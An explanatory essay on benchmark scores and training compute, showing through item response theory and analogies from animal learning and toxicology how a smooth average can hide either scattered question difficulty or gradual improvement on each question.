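# Item difficulty and the gradual rise of benchmark scores with compute

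## Why an average over questions can rise slowly

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks used to measure what an AI system can do. Each question or task is an *item*, usually scored 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and the benchmark score, or accuracy, is the average over all items. On very different benchmarks, scores tend to stay near the bottom for weak systems, climb as developers use more computing power (compute) for training, and level off near the top. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes the relation between score and compute as roughly sigmoidal, or S-shaped. The climb often spans several factors of ten in compute.

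A benchmark's average score can rise slowly with compute in two ways. Individual questions may each go quickly from unsolved to solved, but at very different amounts of compute, so the average rises gradually as more of them are solved. Or the success rate on each question may itself rise slowly. A real benchmark can combine the two in any proportion, and the problem is to find that proportion.

### Compute on a logarithmic axis

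Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Its unit is the FLOP, roughly one addition or multiplication of two numbers. The research group Epoch AI estimates that the largest training run known as of July 2026, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5×10²⁶ FLOP. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), the compute used to train the leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, or about 10,000-fold in total.

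Growth of that kind is hard to show on a linear axis. If the axis were a metre long and the largest run stood at its right end, a run 10,000 times smaller would sit a tenth of a millimetre from the left end, with all smaller runs crowded into that gap. A logarithmic axis gives every factor of ten, called a *decade* or order of magnitude, the same length. The growth since 2020 covers four decades, and a fivefold increase in a year moves the frontier 0.7 decades.

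### Two benchmarks with one average

The staggered benchmark is a hypothetical test of 100 questions. On each question, models go from always failing to always succeeding as compute rises by a tenth of a decade, where a decade is a factor of ten. These transitions are spaced evenly between 10²² and 10²⁶ FLOP, one every 0.04 decades.

The lockstep benchmark is a hypothetical set of 100 equally hard questions. A model trained with 10²² FLOP fails all of them, and a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP solves all of them. Between those two points, each tenfold increase in training compute raises the chance of success on every question by 25 percentage points.

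| Training compute | Average score on either benchmark | Single questions, staggered | Single questions, lockstep |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²³ FLOP | 25% | about 25 always solved, 75 never | each solved a quarter of the time |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 50% | about 50 always solved, 50 never | each solved half the time |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 75% | about 75 always solved, 25 never | each solved three quarters of the time |

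The two averages follow practically the same line when plotted against log compute, so only the answers to individual questions distinguish the benchmarks. If the 10²³ model takes the staggered benchmark ten times, it solves nearly the same 25 questions each time. On the lockstep benchmark, it solves a different set each time, and its total typically varies by about four questions between attempts.

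Stanford AIMS Lab's *Models*, a textbook chapter on measuring AI systems, points out that a person who is asked the same question twice remembers it or gets tired, whereas a model that keeps no memory between queries can answer it any number of times independently. Such repetition lets researchers directly estimate a model's probability of success on a single question, while examiners of people can only infer theirs.

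### The curve of a single question

The *aggregate curve* is the benchmark's average score plotted against log compute. An *item curve* is the probability of success on one item, also plotted against log compute. How quickly the aggregate curve rises depends on where each item curve rises and how wide a range of log compute that rise spans.

Its *threshold* is the compute at which the curve is halfway between its floor and its ceiling. On a question with four options, the floor is 25%, because blind guessing succeeds that often, so with a ceiling of 100% the threshold is the compute at which success reaches 62.5%. The ceiling may be lower, because errors in a benchmark can keep scores below 100%, as Ho and colleagues note. The *difficulty spread* of a benchmark is the standard deviation of its items' thresholds, in decades of compute.

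The *item width* is how much log compute one item curve takes to rise. It can be measured as the distance from 10% to 90% of the rise, or as the standard deviation of position on the log-compute axis, with each stretch of the axis weighted by the share of the total rise that happens there. Using the standard deviation, the staggered benchmark has a difficulty spread of about 1.15 decades and an item width of about 0.03 decades. The lockstep benchmark has a difficulty spread of zero and an item width of 1.15 decades. *Are Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) uses a closely related pair of numbers, though on an axis of models instead of log compute. Its "boundary position" is the midpoint of an item's gain in correctness, and its "boundary width" is the interval that contains the central half of that gain.

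The straight ramps of the lockstep benchmark make for easy arithmetic, but most researchers draw item curves with the logistic function,

σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

The logistic function σ(x) rises from 0 to 1 in a symmetrical S. Its value is 0.5 at x = 0, 0.73 at x = 1 and 0.9 at x = 2.2. If x is the base-ten logarithm of compute, an item curve with threshold b and steepness d per decade is σ(d(x − b)). This curve takes 4.39/d decades to rise from 10% to 90%, and the corresponding logistic distribution has a standard deviation of 1.81/d decades. A question that rises from 10% to 90% over a tenth of a decade therefore has a steepness of about 44, while one that takes four decades has a steepness of about 1.1.

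An aggregate curve can be smooth and S-shaped even if none of its items improves gradually. Suppose that every item curve jumps vertically from 0 to 1 at some threshold amount of compute. The height of the aggregate curve at any amount of compute is then the share of items whose thresholds lie below that amount. If the thresholds are concentrated in the middle and sparser towards both ends, the aggregate curve is an S. With enough items and the right distribution of thresholds, it can come arbitrarily close to an exact logistic curve.

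### Item response theory

Researchers in educational testing worked out most of this for human examinees, decades before language models. Their tool was item response theory (IRT), a family of statistical models that place the ability of test takers and the difficulty of items on one scale. In its simplest form each item has a single parameter:

P = σ(θ − b).

Here P is the probability of a correct answer, θ the test taker's ability and b the item's difficulty. When ability equals difficulty, P is 50%. It rises to 73% when ability is one unit above difficulty and falls to 12% when ability is two units below. Georg Rasch published this model, often called the Rasch model, in 1960. All its item curves have the same shape and differ only in position, so it cannot represent a benchmark in which the chance of success rises quickly on some questions and slowly on others.

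The two-parameter model adds that room:

P = σ(d(θ − b)).

The new parameter d is the item's *discrimination*, which sets how steeply the probability of success rises with ability. Birnbaum (1968), in *Some Latent Trait Models*, worked out this logistic form and treated Rasch's model as the special case in which all items discriminate equally. He also asked whether items differ in discrimination, and results from 3,805 examinees on five tests suggested that they do. The correlation between success on an item and the total score varied from item to item at least five times as much as sampling error could explain.

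As d grows without limit, the curve turns into a vertical jump at b. Birnbaum discussed this limiting case and connected it with the attitude scales that Louis Guttman had developed in 1950. The staggered benchmark is very nearly a Guttman scale, on which each person solves every item below a certain difficulty and none above it, so one can rank test takers without error.

However, ability in these models has no natural unit. Birnbaum showed that for a single item, one can choose any increasing curve and let it define the ability scale. The model can be tested against data only when it includes other items. The steepness of a curve in IRT therefore depends on a scale that the statistician has fixed partly by convention. Log compute is a fixed scale, on which the width of an item curve is measured in decades (factors of ten). Connecting the two scales requires fitting IRT to language models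 of known compute, as *Item Response Scaling Laws* (2026) does.

Testing specialists call the aggregate curve the *test characteristic curve*. Briggs, in *Test Characteristic Curves, Information Functions, and SEM*, defines it as the sum of the item curves, which gives the expected number of correct answers at each level of ability. Dividing by the number of items turns it into an average score. The idea goes back at least to Lord's *A Theory of Test Scores* (1952). Lord drew item curves with the cumulative normal distribution, which after rescaling differs from the logistic by less than one percentage point. He observed that if all items are equivalent, the curve for the whole test has exactly the same shape as the curve for one item.

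Lord illustrated the other case with hypothetical tests of 100 items each. In one, half of the examinees can solve any given item. In another, the items are just as closely related to ability, but their difficulties are spread evenly from items that almost everyone solves to items that almost no one does. By Lord's formulas, ability must increase one and a half times as much on the mixed test to produce the same rise in the average score. Two things make the average rise slowly on that test: the chance of solving each item increases gradually with ability, and the items differ in difficulty. Because the variances from these two sources add, we can calculate how much each contributes.

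### What depends on the answer

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes "emergent" abilities, such as multi-step reasoning, which are absent in smaller models and appear suddenly once model size or compute passes some point. Researchers dispute whether the suddenness is real. Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2023 that the choice of metric can produce it, because an all-or-nothing score such as exact match may jump while the probability that the model assigns to the right words rises smoothly. The dispute matters in practice because, as *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) warns, if abilities do arrive abruptly, they are hard to predict by extrapolating from smaller models.

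That argument mostly concerns scores that jump, but averaging over questions also risks hiding jumps inside a smooth score. Suppose that training compute keeps growing by 0.7 orders of magnitude (about fivefold) a year and that nothing else about the models changes. Either imaginary benchmark then takes almost six years to go from 0% to 100%. On the lockstep benchmark, the success rate on a particular task passes through 5%, 10% and 20% long before it becomes high, so a team watching that task gets years of warning. On the staggered benchmark, models go from almost always failing the same task to doing it reliably in about seven weeks.

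The staggered benchmark can still be predicted. Models begin to solve its questions in a fixed order as compute grows, so someone who knows a question's place in that order can estimate when that will happen. The estimate has to use results on the other questions, because earlier results on the question itself are all zeros.

When a score climbs slowly because the questions have scattered thresholds, the length of the climb depends largely on which questions the benchmark's makers chose. If the makers of the staggered benchmark had kept only the questions with thresholds between 10²³·⁵ and 10²⁴·⁵ FLOP, the score would run from floor to ceiling in about one decade of compute instead of four, with the same models. If they had instead removed those questions and kept the rest, the score would stall halfway up for a decade of compute while the models went on improving. On the lockstep benchmark,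 where the climb is long because each item curve is wide, no selection of questions would change the curve, so its length reflects how the systems improve on those questions.

In *The Relation of Test Score to the Ability Underlying the Test*, Lord (1952) wrote that a score depends so heavily on the test's items that two tests of the same ability can make the same group of people look mostly incompetent or mostly able. Test designers have long chosen the spread of item difficulties deliberately. Lord also described the trade-off involved, which is that items bunched around one level of ability measure best near that level, while a wide spread covers more levels less precisely. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, apply this to language models. They write the benchmark score as an average of the model's performance at each item's difficulty,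 so every item adds equal weight at its own difficulty. A model can therefore make large gains at a difficulty where the benchmark has no questions, and its score will barely move.

Ho and colleagues fit a logistic curve to each benchmark as a whole, using the formula of the two-parameter model but treating the entire benchmark as a single item. They interpret the slope as reflecting how widely the benchmark's tasks vary in difficulty. That may well be right, but it does not follow from the fit, because the staggered and lockstep benchmarks would have the same fitted slope even though all the tasks in the lockstep benchmark are equally difficult.

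## Splitting the width of a curve into two parts

If the success rate on a question rises from 0% to 100% as compute grows and never falls, its item curve has every property of a cumulative distribution function, which gives the probability that a random quantity is at or below a value x. Treating the curve this way weights each stretch of the log-compute axis by its share of the rise, as the definition of item width already does. The ordinary rules for means and variances then apply to curves, even if no such random quantity exists in the model or the question.

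### The derivation

Let x be the base-ten logarithm of training compute, and let Pᵢ(x) be the probability of success on item i, one of n items. The curve of item i has a mean position mᵢ and a variance vᵢ, which is the square of its item width in standard-deviation form. The aggregate curve is the average

A(x) = (1/n) Σ Pᵢ(x).

An average of cumulative distribution functions is itself one. Statisticians call it a mixture, because it describes a draw in two steps: pick an item at random, then pick a position x at random according to that item's curve. The mean of the mixture, M, is the average of the mᵢ. Its variance V is the average of (x − M)² over all such draws. The distance from M breaks into two pieces:

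x − M = (x − mᵢ) + (mᵢ − M).

Squaring the right-hand side gives (x − mᵢ)², (mᵢ − M)² and the cross product 2(x − mᵢ)(mᵢ − M). Now average over the positions on item i's own curve. The squared distance from mᵢ averages to vᵢ, by definition, and the squared distance between mᵢ and M is a constant. The cross product averages to zero, because positions above and below an item's mean balance out. Averaging over the items as well leaves

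V = (average of the vᵢ) + (variance of the mᵢ).

The average of the vᵢ comes from item width, and the variance of the mᵢ comes from differences in difficulty. The *spread share* is the variance of the mᵢ divided by V. On the staggered benchmark, where each question switches within a tenth of a decade, item width contributes about 0.0008 to V and differences in difficulty contribute about 1.33, so the spread share is above 99.9%. On the lockstep benchmark, where all questions are equally hard, the spread share is zero.

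The equation uses the mean position of each curve, but the difficulty spread uses thresholds, the points halfway up each curve. The mean and the threshold are the same for a symmetrical curve. If a curve rises quickly and then slowly approaches its ceiling, its mean is to the right of its threshold. If all the items' curves are asymmetric by the same amount, every mean differs from its threshold equally, so the spread is unchanged. Otherwise, the spread has to be calculated from the means instead of the thresholds.

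A logistic item has the curve σ((x − b)/s), where b is the threshold and the scale s is the reciprocal of the steepness d. Its variance is π²s²/3, or about 3.29s², so its standard deviation is about 1.81s. The scale is easy to mistake for the standard deviation, and *Tolerance Distribution*, a page in the documentation for SAS statistical software, notes that the two differ for logistic curves. Using s² as the variance understates the contribution of item width by a factor of 3.3.

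When items have different scales, the item-width term depends on the average of s², which is larger than the square of the average s. Suppose half the items have s = 0.1 and half have s = 0.5. The average of the squares is 0.13, which gives a variance of 0.43. The average scale is 0.3, and using its square instead would give a variance of 0.30, which is almost a third too low. A few items with very wide curves can therefore account for most of the item-width term.

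### What the split assumes

The derivation assumes that no item curve falls as compute grows, that all curves share one compute axis, that each has a finite variance, and that every item counts equally in the score. Some real curves do fall, which calls for separate checks. The thresholds need not be normally distributed, and the item curves need not have the same shape. The equation holds exactly even if difficulty and width are related, for example if the hardest questions have the widest curves.

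In practice, the hardest requirement to meet is data on both ends of every curve. Variance depends on squared distances, so a small part of the rise can add a lot to the variance if it happens far from the mean. If 5% of an item's rise lies three decades from its mean, that part adds 0.45 to the variance, which equals the entire variance of a curve with a standard deviation of 0.67 decades. When no model in the data is weak enough or strong enough to show those tails, their estimated shape depends on the type of curve the researcher chose.

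Real items also rarely run from 0% to 100%. Let item i have a floor cᵢ and a ceiling uᵢ, and let hᵢ = uᵢ − cᵢ be the height of its rise. The rescaled curve

Gᵢ(x) = (Pᵢ(x) − cᵢ) / hᵢ

does run from 0 to 1. Take a question with four options, on which guessing succeeds 25% of the time and faulty grading caps success at 95%. The height is 70 percentage points, and an observed success rate of 60% is halfway up, since (60 − 25)/70 = 0.5.

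The aggregate is rescaled in the same way, by subtracting the average floor and dividing by the average height. The result is still a mixture, but each item's weight is now proportional to its height. If both have a ceiling of 100%, a four-option question counts three quarters as much as a free-form question, because a quarter of its score can be obtained by guessing. The variance equation still holds if its averages and the variance of the mᵢ use these weights.

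An item that no model can ever solve, perhaps because its answer key is wrong, has a height of zero and drops out of the calculation. An item that no model has solved yet looks the same in the data but should be included, usually with a threshold far to the right. Leaving it out makes the spread in difficulty look smaller than it is.

### Two benchmarks of equal width

Benchmark A, another hypothetical test, has logistic items with a scale of 0.2, which gives each an item width of 0.363 decades. Its thresholds follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1.0 decade. Benchmark B swaps the two numbers, with an item width of 1.0 decade and a threshold standard deviation of 0.363 decades. In both cases the variances are 0.132 and 1.0, which add up to 1.132, and the square root of that is 1.06 decades.

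| | Benchmark A | Benchmark B |
|---|---|---|
| Item width (standard deviation) | 0.363 decades | 1.0 decade |
| Difficulty spread | 1.0 decade | 0.363 decades |
| Width of the aggregate curve (standard deviation) | 1.06 decades | 1.06 decades |
| Spread share | 88% | 12% |
| Rise of one item from 10% to 90% | 0.9 decades | 2.4 decades |
| Rise of the aggregate from 10% to 90% | 2.7 decades | 2.6 decades |

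If both curves have the same midpoint, they are never more than 1.7 percentage points apart. The gap is largest about three quarters of a decade above the midpoint, where the score is 76.0% on A and 77.7% on B, and at the same distance below the midpoint. This gap is hard to detect, because the standard error of a single score of 76% is 1.9 points on a test of 500 questions, treated as a random sample from a larger pool. The true width of a curve is also not known in advance, and narrowing A's curve by about 5% brings it within one point of B's everywhere.

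The two benchmarks differ greatly in how often a model solves individual questions. A model at the midpoint scores 50% on either benchmark. On A, it solves a third of the questions more than 90% of the time and another third less than 10% of the time. On B, fewer than one question in a thousand falls into either of those ranges, and the model's success rate is between 34% and 66% on about two thirds of the questions. Twenty attempts at each question would be enough to tell the benchmarks apart.

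Biologists who study how single cells respond to drugs have used the same remedy. *Characterizing heterogeneous single-cell dose responses computationally and experimentally using threshold inhibition surfaces* describes four simulated cell populations whose average responses to a drug were practically indistinguishable. The populations were easy to tell apart once the researchers measured, at each dose, the share of cells whose signalling had dropped below a fixed level, such as 60% of its starting value.

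### Why no fit to the average can settle the matter

A and B differ slightly, but after a small change to the example, the scores alone would not reveal the split, however large the benchmark and however many models were tested. The change is to replace the logistic items with normal-ogive items, the kind that Lord used, whose curves are cumulative normal distributions. The probability of success is then Φ((x − b)/w), where Φ is the standard cumulative normal distribution and w is the item width. Equivalently, the model succeeds when x exceeds b + e, where e is a normally distributed error with standard deviation w.

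Let the thresholds b also follow a normal distribution, with mean μ and standard deviation τ. The sum b + e of two independent normal quantities is normal, and its variance is w² + τ². The aggregate curve is therefore

A(x) = Φ((x − μ) / √(w² + τ²)).

The formula depends on w and τ only through the sum w² + τ², so all benchmarks with the same sum produce exactly the same curve. For example, a benchmark with w = 0 and τ = 1 has the same curve as one with w = 1 and τ = 0. Testing more models, adding more questions or reducing noise would not help to tell them apart. In statistical terms, the split is not identifiable from the aggregate scores.

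The 1.7-point gap between A and B exists because logistic curves have heavier tails than normal ones. A researcher can infer the split from this gap only if they already know that the items are logistic and the thresholds normal. Other assumptions can produce the same shape, since even items that jump vertically can add up to a logistic aggregate. An estimate of the spread share based on the shape of an average score therefore mostly reflects the researcher's assumptions.

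The two variances add up to V, so neither can be larger than V. If a benchmark's aggregate score rises with a standard deviation of 0.2 decades of compute, its difficulty spread and the root-mean-square width of its items are each at most 0.2 decades. If the score takes several decades to rise, this limit rules out very little. Only results on individual items can determine how large each variance is.

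### Widths do not add

Variances add, and the width of a curve is the square root of a variance, so widths combine like the sides of a right-angled triangle, with the total as the hypotenuse. Engineers call this adding in quadrature, and it makes a share of the spread easy to misread.

Suppose that difficulty and item width each account for half the variance of a curve whose standard deviation is 1 decade. Removing either component leaves a variance of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.71 decades, so the curve narrows by only 29%. Halving the curve's width requires removing a component that accounts for three quarters of the variance.

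On benchmark A, making all questions equally hard would reduce the width from 1.06 to 0.36 decades, a cut of 66%. Making every question switch abruptly, with the thresholds unchanged, would reduce it only to 1.00, a cut of 6%. These cuts do not add up to 100%, and they differ from the shares of the variance, which are 88% for the spread in difficulty and 12% for gradual switching. A spread share of 88% therefore does not mean that difficulty accounts for 88% of the compute range.

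Because the two widths add in quadrature, the smaller one has little effect on the total. An item width one third as large as the difficulty spread widens the aggregate curve by only about 5%. A benchmark's score can therefore rise almost exactly as it would if each question switched abruptly from unreliable to reliable, even when some questions need a tenfold increase in compute to make that change.

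### The averaging problem in learning curves

Psychologists faced the same problem in studying learning, with practice in place of compute and individual learners in place of questions. *Slow or sudden* (Moore and Kuchibhotla, 2022) traces it to the 1930s, when the psychologist Krechevsky insisted that only the study of individual animals yields valid information about behaviour. According to *One Giant Leap for Categorizers* (Smith and Ell, 2015), William Estes warned in 1956 that an average curve can arise from an infinite variety of individual curves, so averaged data generally cannot reveal the form of individual learning.

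Smith and Ell illustrated the point with 50 simulated learners, each of whom completed 100 blocks of six trials. Every learner performed near chance until a particular block and almost perfectly from then on. The jump came at block 50 on average, with a standard deviation of 32 blocks. Average performance across learners rose smoothly, although no learner improved gradually. The learners correspond to the questions in the staggered benchmark.

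The best-known modern case concerns conditioning, in which an animal learns that a signal predicts an event such as food. Gallistel, Fairhurst and Balsam argued in "The learning curve" (2004) that the gradual rise of conditioned responding is an artefact of averaging over animals. On their account, each animal accumulates evidence about the signal until the evidence passes a decision threshold, and then starts responding at full strength. If each animal is equally likely to cross its threshold at any time, the average of these sudden steps is an exponential curve, which is also what theories of gradual learning predict. Harris (2011) sets out this argument and tests it in *The acquisition of conditioned responding*.

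Gallistel and colleagues therefore examined individual records from various conditioning procedures. They proposed fitting each animal's record with a Weibull function, which can describe either a gradual rise or a near-vertical step. They also gave an algorithm for finding the trial at which the response rate changes most abruptly. In their survey, responding appeared more suddenly in individual animals than one would expect from gradual learning.

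Harris used the same tools and reached the opposite conclusion. Rats heard or saw a 30-second signal 20 times a day for 18 days, and a food pellet followed each time. Harris counted how often each rat put its head into the food tray during the signal, and subtracted the count for the 30 seconds before it. The average over rats followed an exponential curve almost perfectly (R² = 0.99), which fits either theory. Harris then fitted a Weibull function to the data from each of 22 rats. On average, a rat reached 10% of its final response rate on trial 24 and needed another 129 trials to reach 90%. This rise took as few as 7 trials in one rat and as many as 357 in another. With a different correction for baseline activity, the average rise took 97 trials.

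These numbers are enough for a rough split. Average responding rose for about 12 days, or 240 trials, but 21 of the 22 rats had started to respond within the first 40 trials. Differences in when the rats started can therefore explain only a small part of the rise. Most of it must come from slow improvement within individual rats and from differences in how slowly they improved.

Harris also found a flaw in one piece of evidence for sudden learning. When researchers line up the animals' records at the trial the algorithm picks out, the average shows a sharp step, as it did for Harris's rats. But simulated rats that learned gradually, with random variation from trial to trial, produced nearly the same step. The algorithm selects large differences between neighbouring trials, which chance fluctuations produce. Lining up benchmark questions at the first model that solves each one would similarly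 create a false jump, because some first successes are luck.

Some learners do change suddenly. Smith and Ell analysed people who had to discover a simple rule for sorting striped patterns into two categories. They aligned the records at the block where each person began a sustained run of at least 83% correct. Accuracy averaged 56% before that point and 97% after it, and 40 percentage points of the improvement came between two consecutive blocks of six trials. This alignment is also open to bias, because a high-scoring block just before the run would have counted as part of it. Smith and Ell simulated 676 combinations of true accuracy before and after the change, 10,000 times each, and found that the bias was negligible for a change as large as the one they observed.

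Humans who learn a rule suddenly and rats that learn gradually can thus produce similar averages, so we cannot tell from a smooth average whether individuals improve gradually or suddenly. Gallistel and colleagues had to examine individual animals to make their case, and Harris had to do the same to contest it. The arithmetic of averaging also applies to language models, though the findings about animals do not.

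Individual records, though, are noisy. Harris's Weibull curves explained on average only 30% of the trial-to-trial variation in a rat's responses. In *Risks of drawing inferences about cognitive processes from model fits*, Estes and Maddox (2005) weighed the risks of fitting models to individual performance against those of fitting them to averages. Experimenters can reduce noise by repeating a trial with a language model, but not with an animal, because it goes through each stage of learning only once.

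Even for a single learner, the width of the curve depends on what the experimenter scores. Moore and Kuchibhotla point out that averaging over a whole training session hides sudden improvements within it. They also describe mice that learned to lick for water after one tone and not to lick after another. Early in training, the mice distinguished the tones better on occasional trials when no water was available than on ordinary trials. The same animals seemed to learn quickly and at similar rates on the trials without water, but slowly and at very different rates on ordinary trials.

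### Tolerance and chance in dose-response studies

Toxicologists face the same ambiguity when they plot the share of animals killed against dose. The usual S-shaped curve, the probit model, is a cumulative normal distribution over the logarithm of the dose. According to the standard explanation, each animal has a fixed tolerance and dies if the dose reaches it, so the curve reflects how tolerances vary. *A more holistic view of the logarithmic dose–response curve offers greater insights* applies the idea to cells within one body. A muscle cell exposed to insulin takes up glucose fully or not at all, and the whole organism's response is graded because its cells have different thresholds.

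In *The Individual Tolerance Concept Is Not the Sole Explanation*, Newman and McCloskey (2000) tested a rival explanation, in which all animals are alike and die at random. Repeated exposures can distinguish this from individual tolerance, but a single exposure cannot. Suppose that a dose kills half of a population and the survivors recover fully before receiving it again. If each animal has a fixed tolerance, almost none of the survivors die the second time, because the first dose already killed the animals that could not tolerate it. If deaths are random, each dose kills half of the remaining animals, and the population falls to 50%, 25% and then 12.5% of its original size.

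Newman and McCloskey measured the two influences directly by exposing the same 40 zebrafish to an anaesthetic five times, a week apart, and timing how long each took to lose consciousness. After adjusting for body weight and differences between trials, they estimated that the variance in log time was 0.220 between fish and 0.084 within fish. Fixed differences between fish made up 72% of the variance, which is closely analogous to a spread share.

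Newman and McCloskey's experiments with mosquitofish gave different results. Of 360 fish exposed to a lethal concentration of salt, 56% died. After at least four weeks of recovery, the survivors faced the lethal concentration again, alongside fish that had previously been exposed only to a harmless one. If each fish had a fixed tolerance, the survivors should have fared much better, but the two groups showed no statistically significant difference in survival time. An experiment with the pesticide pentachlorophenol also did not support fixed tolerances. Newman and McCloskey concluded that neither explanation is sufficient alone.

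The balance can also depend on which animals are in the sample. *Mortality Pattern of Poecilus cupreus Beetles after Repeated Topical Exposure to Insecticide* (Sowa, Bednarska and Laskowski, 2024) reports an experiment in which ground beetles received the same dose of insecticide three times, about a month apart. Among beetles from unsprayed meadows, far more died after the first dose than after either later dose, as expected if each beetle has a fixed tolerance. Among beetles from regularly sprayed rapeseed fields, the death rate was about the same after the first and second doses, as expected if chance determines which beetles die. When the researchers fitted mathematical models of both explanations to the data, neither fit clearly better.

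Sowa and colleagues favour fixed tolerances in both habitats. They argue that years of spraying may already have killed the most sensitive beetles in the fields, leaving a population with such similar tolerances that deaths look random. Filtering a benchmark by difficulty similarly lowers its spread share. If its makers discard the questions that are very easy or very hard for current models, the remaining thresholds lie closer together, and item width accounts for more of the variance even though no item curve has changed.

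## Deciding what counts as one question's curve

The variance equation assumes that a model has one probability of success on each question. To define that probability, a researcher has to decide what varies between attempts, what counts as success, and which quantity goes on the horizontal axis. Each decision can change the item width, and with it the spread share, even if the models and questions stay the same.

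### What varies between attempts

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and it usually draws each token at random from a probability distribution. The same model can therefore get a question right on one attempt and wrong on the next. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) calls this variation "prediction noise". An item curve based on repeated answers describes what the user of a finished model experiences, and it requires only extra queries.

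The width of such a curve depends on the sampling temperature, which controls how random the draws are. Suppose a question has two possible one-token answers, and the log odds of the model picking the right one at temperature 1 grow steadily with log compute. Sampling at temperature T divides the log odds by T, so halving the temperature halves the item width without moving the threshold. At temperature zero the model always gives its preferred answer, so the curve becomes a vertical jump.

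Repeated answers can also be less informative than they seem. *Benchmarks as Random Variables*, by Buran and Čadek, models results on the mathematics test AIME 2025 and on Toolathlon, a benchmark for agents that use software tools. Results varied more than independent draws would under a Rasch model, in which only ability and difficulty set the chance of success. Adding one parameter for the excess variation improved the fit markedly. The ranking of the systems barely changed, but the analysis showed that standard methods substantially underestimate the uncertainty.

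Chance also affects training, because a random seed determines a model's starting weights and often the order of its training data. Two runs of the same design can therefore produce models with different abilities. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, tracked individual test items during the training of the openly available Pythia models. They used five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), with ten seeds at each size. One item required the model to continue a sequence of digits it had just seen.

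In the runs the researchers plotted, the probability of the right token stayed very low and then jumped between two neighbouring checkpoints (saved copies of the model). Most checkpoints are 1,000 training steps apart, so after step 10,000 such a jump spans at most 0.04 decades of the run's compute. The timing of the jump differed from seed to seed, so an average over seeds rises much more slowly than a single run. Some of the smaller models never learned the digit task, while all ten runs at each of the two largest sizes did, and larger models learned it earlier on average. The jumps also reflect a real change inside the model. Attention patterns control how a model draws on earlier tokens, and when the researchers copied these patterns from the later checkpoint into the earlier one, they recovered most of the gain.

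Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, found a similar contrast when they varied model size. They trained small language models to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40 digits, using 200 seeds at each size. At many sizes the scores formed two clusters, one for runs that handled the longer numbers and one for runs that failed. The most common score jumped at a certain size, but the average score and the share of runs above 20% accuracy rose more gradually. The exception was between two and three layers, where highly successful runs appeared abruptly. They interpret this step as marking the minimum capacity that the task requires.

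Training hundreds of large models would have cost too much, so for a more realistic test the researchers took two Qwen2.5 models, reset the last attention layer and the output layer to random values, and trained them further. They did this 80 times for each mixture of training data. The test was MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects. When MMLU examples made up 10% of the data, the runs of the 0.5-billion-parameter model split into two groups. One group scored near 0% because it did not produce valid answers, and the other scored at or above the guessing rate of 25%. The 1.5-billion-parameter model scored around or above the guessing rate after every reset. The two groups remained when the researchers replaced accuracy with a continuous measure of error (p < 0.001), so pass-or-fail scoring had not created them. However, this experiment mostly shows how models relearn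 an answer format after a partial reset, and it gives little evidence about how they acquire knowledge.

A plot with one training run per size can hide all this. Zhao and colleagues note that the same seed gives unrelated starting weights to models of different sizes, so each size is an independent random draw. Suppose the chance of learning an item is 20%, 50% and 80% at three successive sizes. With one model trained at each size, there is a one-in-five chance that a larger model fails the item after a smaller one has solved it.

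Item width can therefore come from a spread of thresholds across runs, not just across questions. By the same variance equation, the variance of a seed-averaged curve is the average variance within runs plus the variance of the runs' positions. Suppose researchers track many runs of one model across checkpoints. On average, an item's curve has a variance of 0.04 within a run, and differences between seeds add 0.25. The items' average positions have a variance of 1.0. For curves averaged over seeds, the total variance is 1.29 and the spread share is 78%.

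In a single run, a question learned late by chance looks the same as a hard question, so luck counts as difficulty and the spread share rises to 97%. This assumes that the seed affects each question separately. If the seed shifts all questions together, as a failure to learn the answer format would, the single run's aggregate curve has a variance of only 1.04, and the spread share is 96%.

Repeated answers help to separate the two kinds of chance. Suppose that models with about the same compute solve a question half the time on average. Either each model succeeds on about half its attempts, or half the models always succeed and the rest always fail. If p is the success probability of one model and P is the average of p over the models, then

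P(1 − P) = (average of p(1 − p)) + (variance of p).

The first term on the right comes from repeated answers and the second from differences between models. This is the law of total variance, which *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* uses to separate prediction noise from the noise due to the choice of questions. With K attempts per model, p(1 − p) calculated from observed success rates is too low on average. Multiplying it by K/(K − 1) corrects this. With one attempt per model, every observed rate is 0 or 1, so the two terms cannot be separated. Even with many attempts, the second term includes differences in training data and design unless the models differ only in their seeds.

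Researchers can also reword a question or change the numbers in an arithmetic problem. Differences between the thresholds of five such versions count towards item width if the versions are treated as one item, and towards difficulty spread if they are treated as five. The total variance is the same either way. Baherwani and colleagues used one fixed example per task in their main analysis because the time of learning varied slightly between examples.

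The right source of randomness to average over depends on what the curve is for. Repeated answers to the same prompt measure how reliable an existing model is on that prompt. Averaging over different wordings comes closer to measuring how reliably the model performs a skill for users who phrase their requests differently. A forecast for a model that hasn't been trained yet has to include variation between training seeds, because no one knows in advance how its training run will turn out.

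### What counts as success

The score for a multiple-choice question can be the probability that the model assigns to the right option, or top-choice accuracy, which is 1 if the right option is the model's first choice and 0 otherwise. Probability preserves small improvements. Most benchmarks use top-choice accuracy, but a single model with a fixed prompt always gets the same score on it, so any width in the item curve must come from differences between training runs or wordings.

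Free-form answers often have to match a reference exactly, so their length matters. Let x be log compute, and suppose that the model gets each token right with probability σ((x − b)/s), where b is the token's threshold and s the logistic scale. If an answer has L tokens and errors are independent, the whole answer is right with probability

σ((x − b)/s)^L.

For a ten-token answer to be right half the time, each token must be right with probability 0.5^(1/10), or 93.3%. The logistic curve for a single token reaches that height at 2.63s above b. By the same calculation, the whole answer reaches 10% at 1.35s above b and 90% at 4.55s above b. Its rise from 10% to 90% therefore spans 3.20s, compared with 4.39s for a single token.

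| Tokens that must all be right | Threshold, relative to one token | Rise from 10% to 90% | Item width (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 4.39s | 1.81s |
| 10 | 2.63s higher | 3.20s | 1.32s |
| 100 | 4.97s higher | 3.10s | 1.29s |

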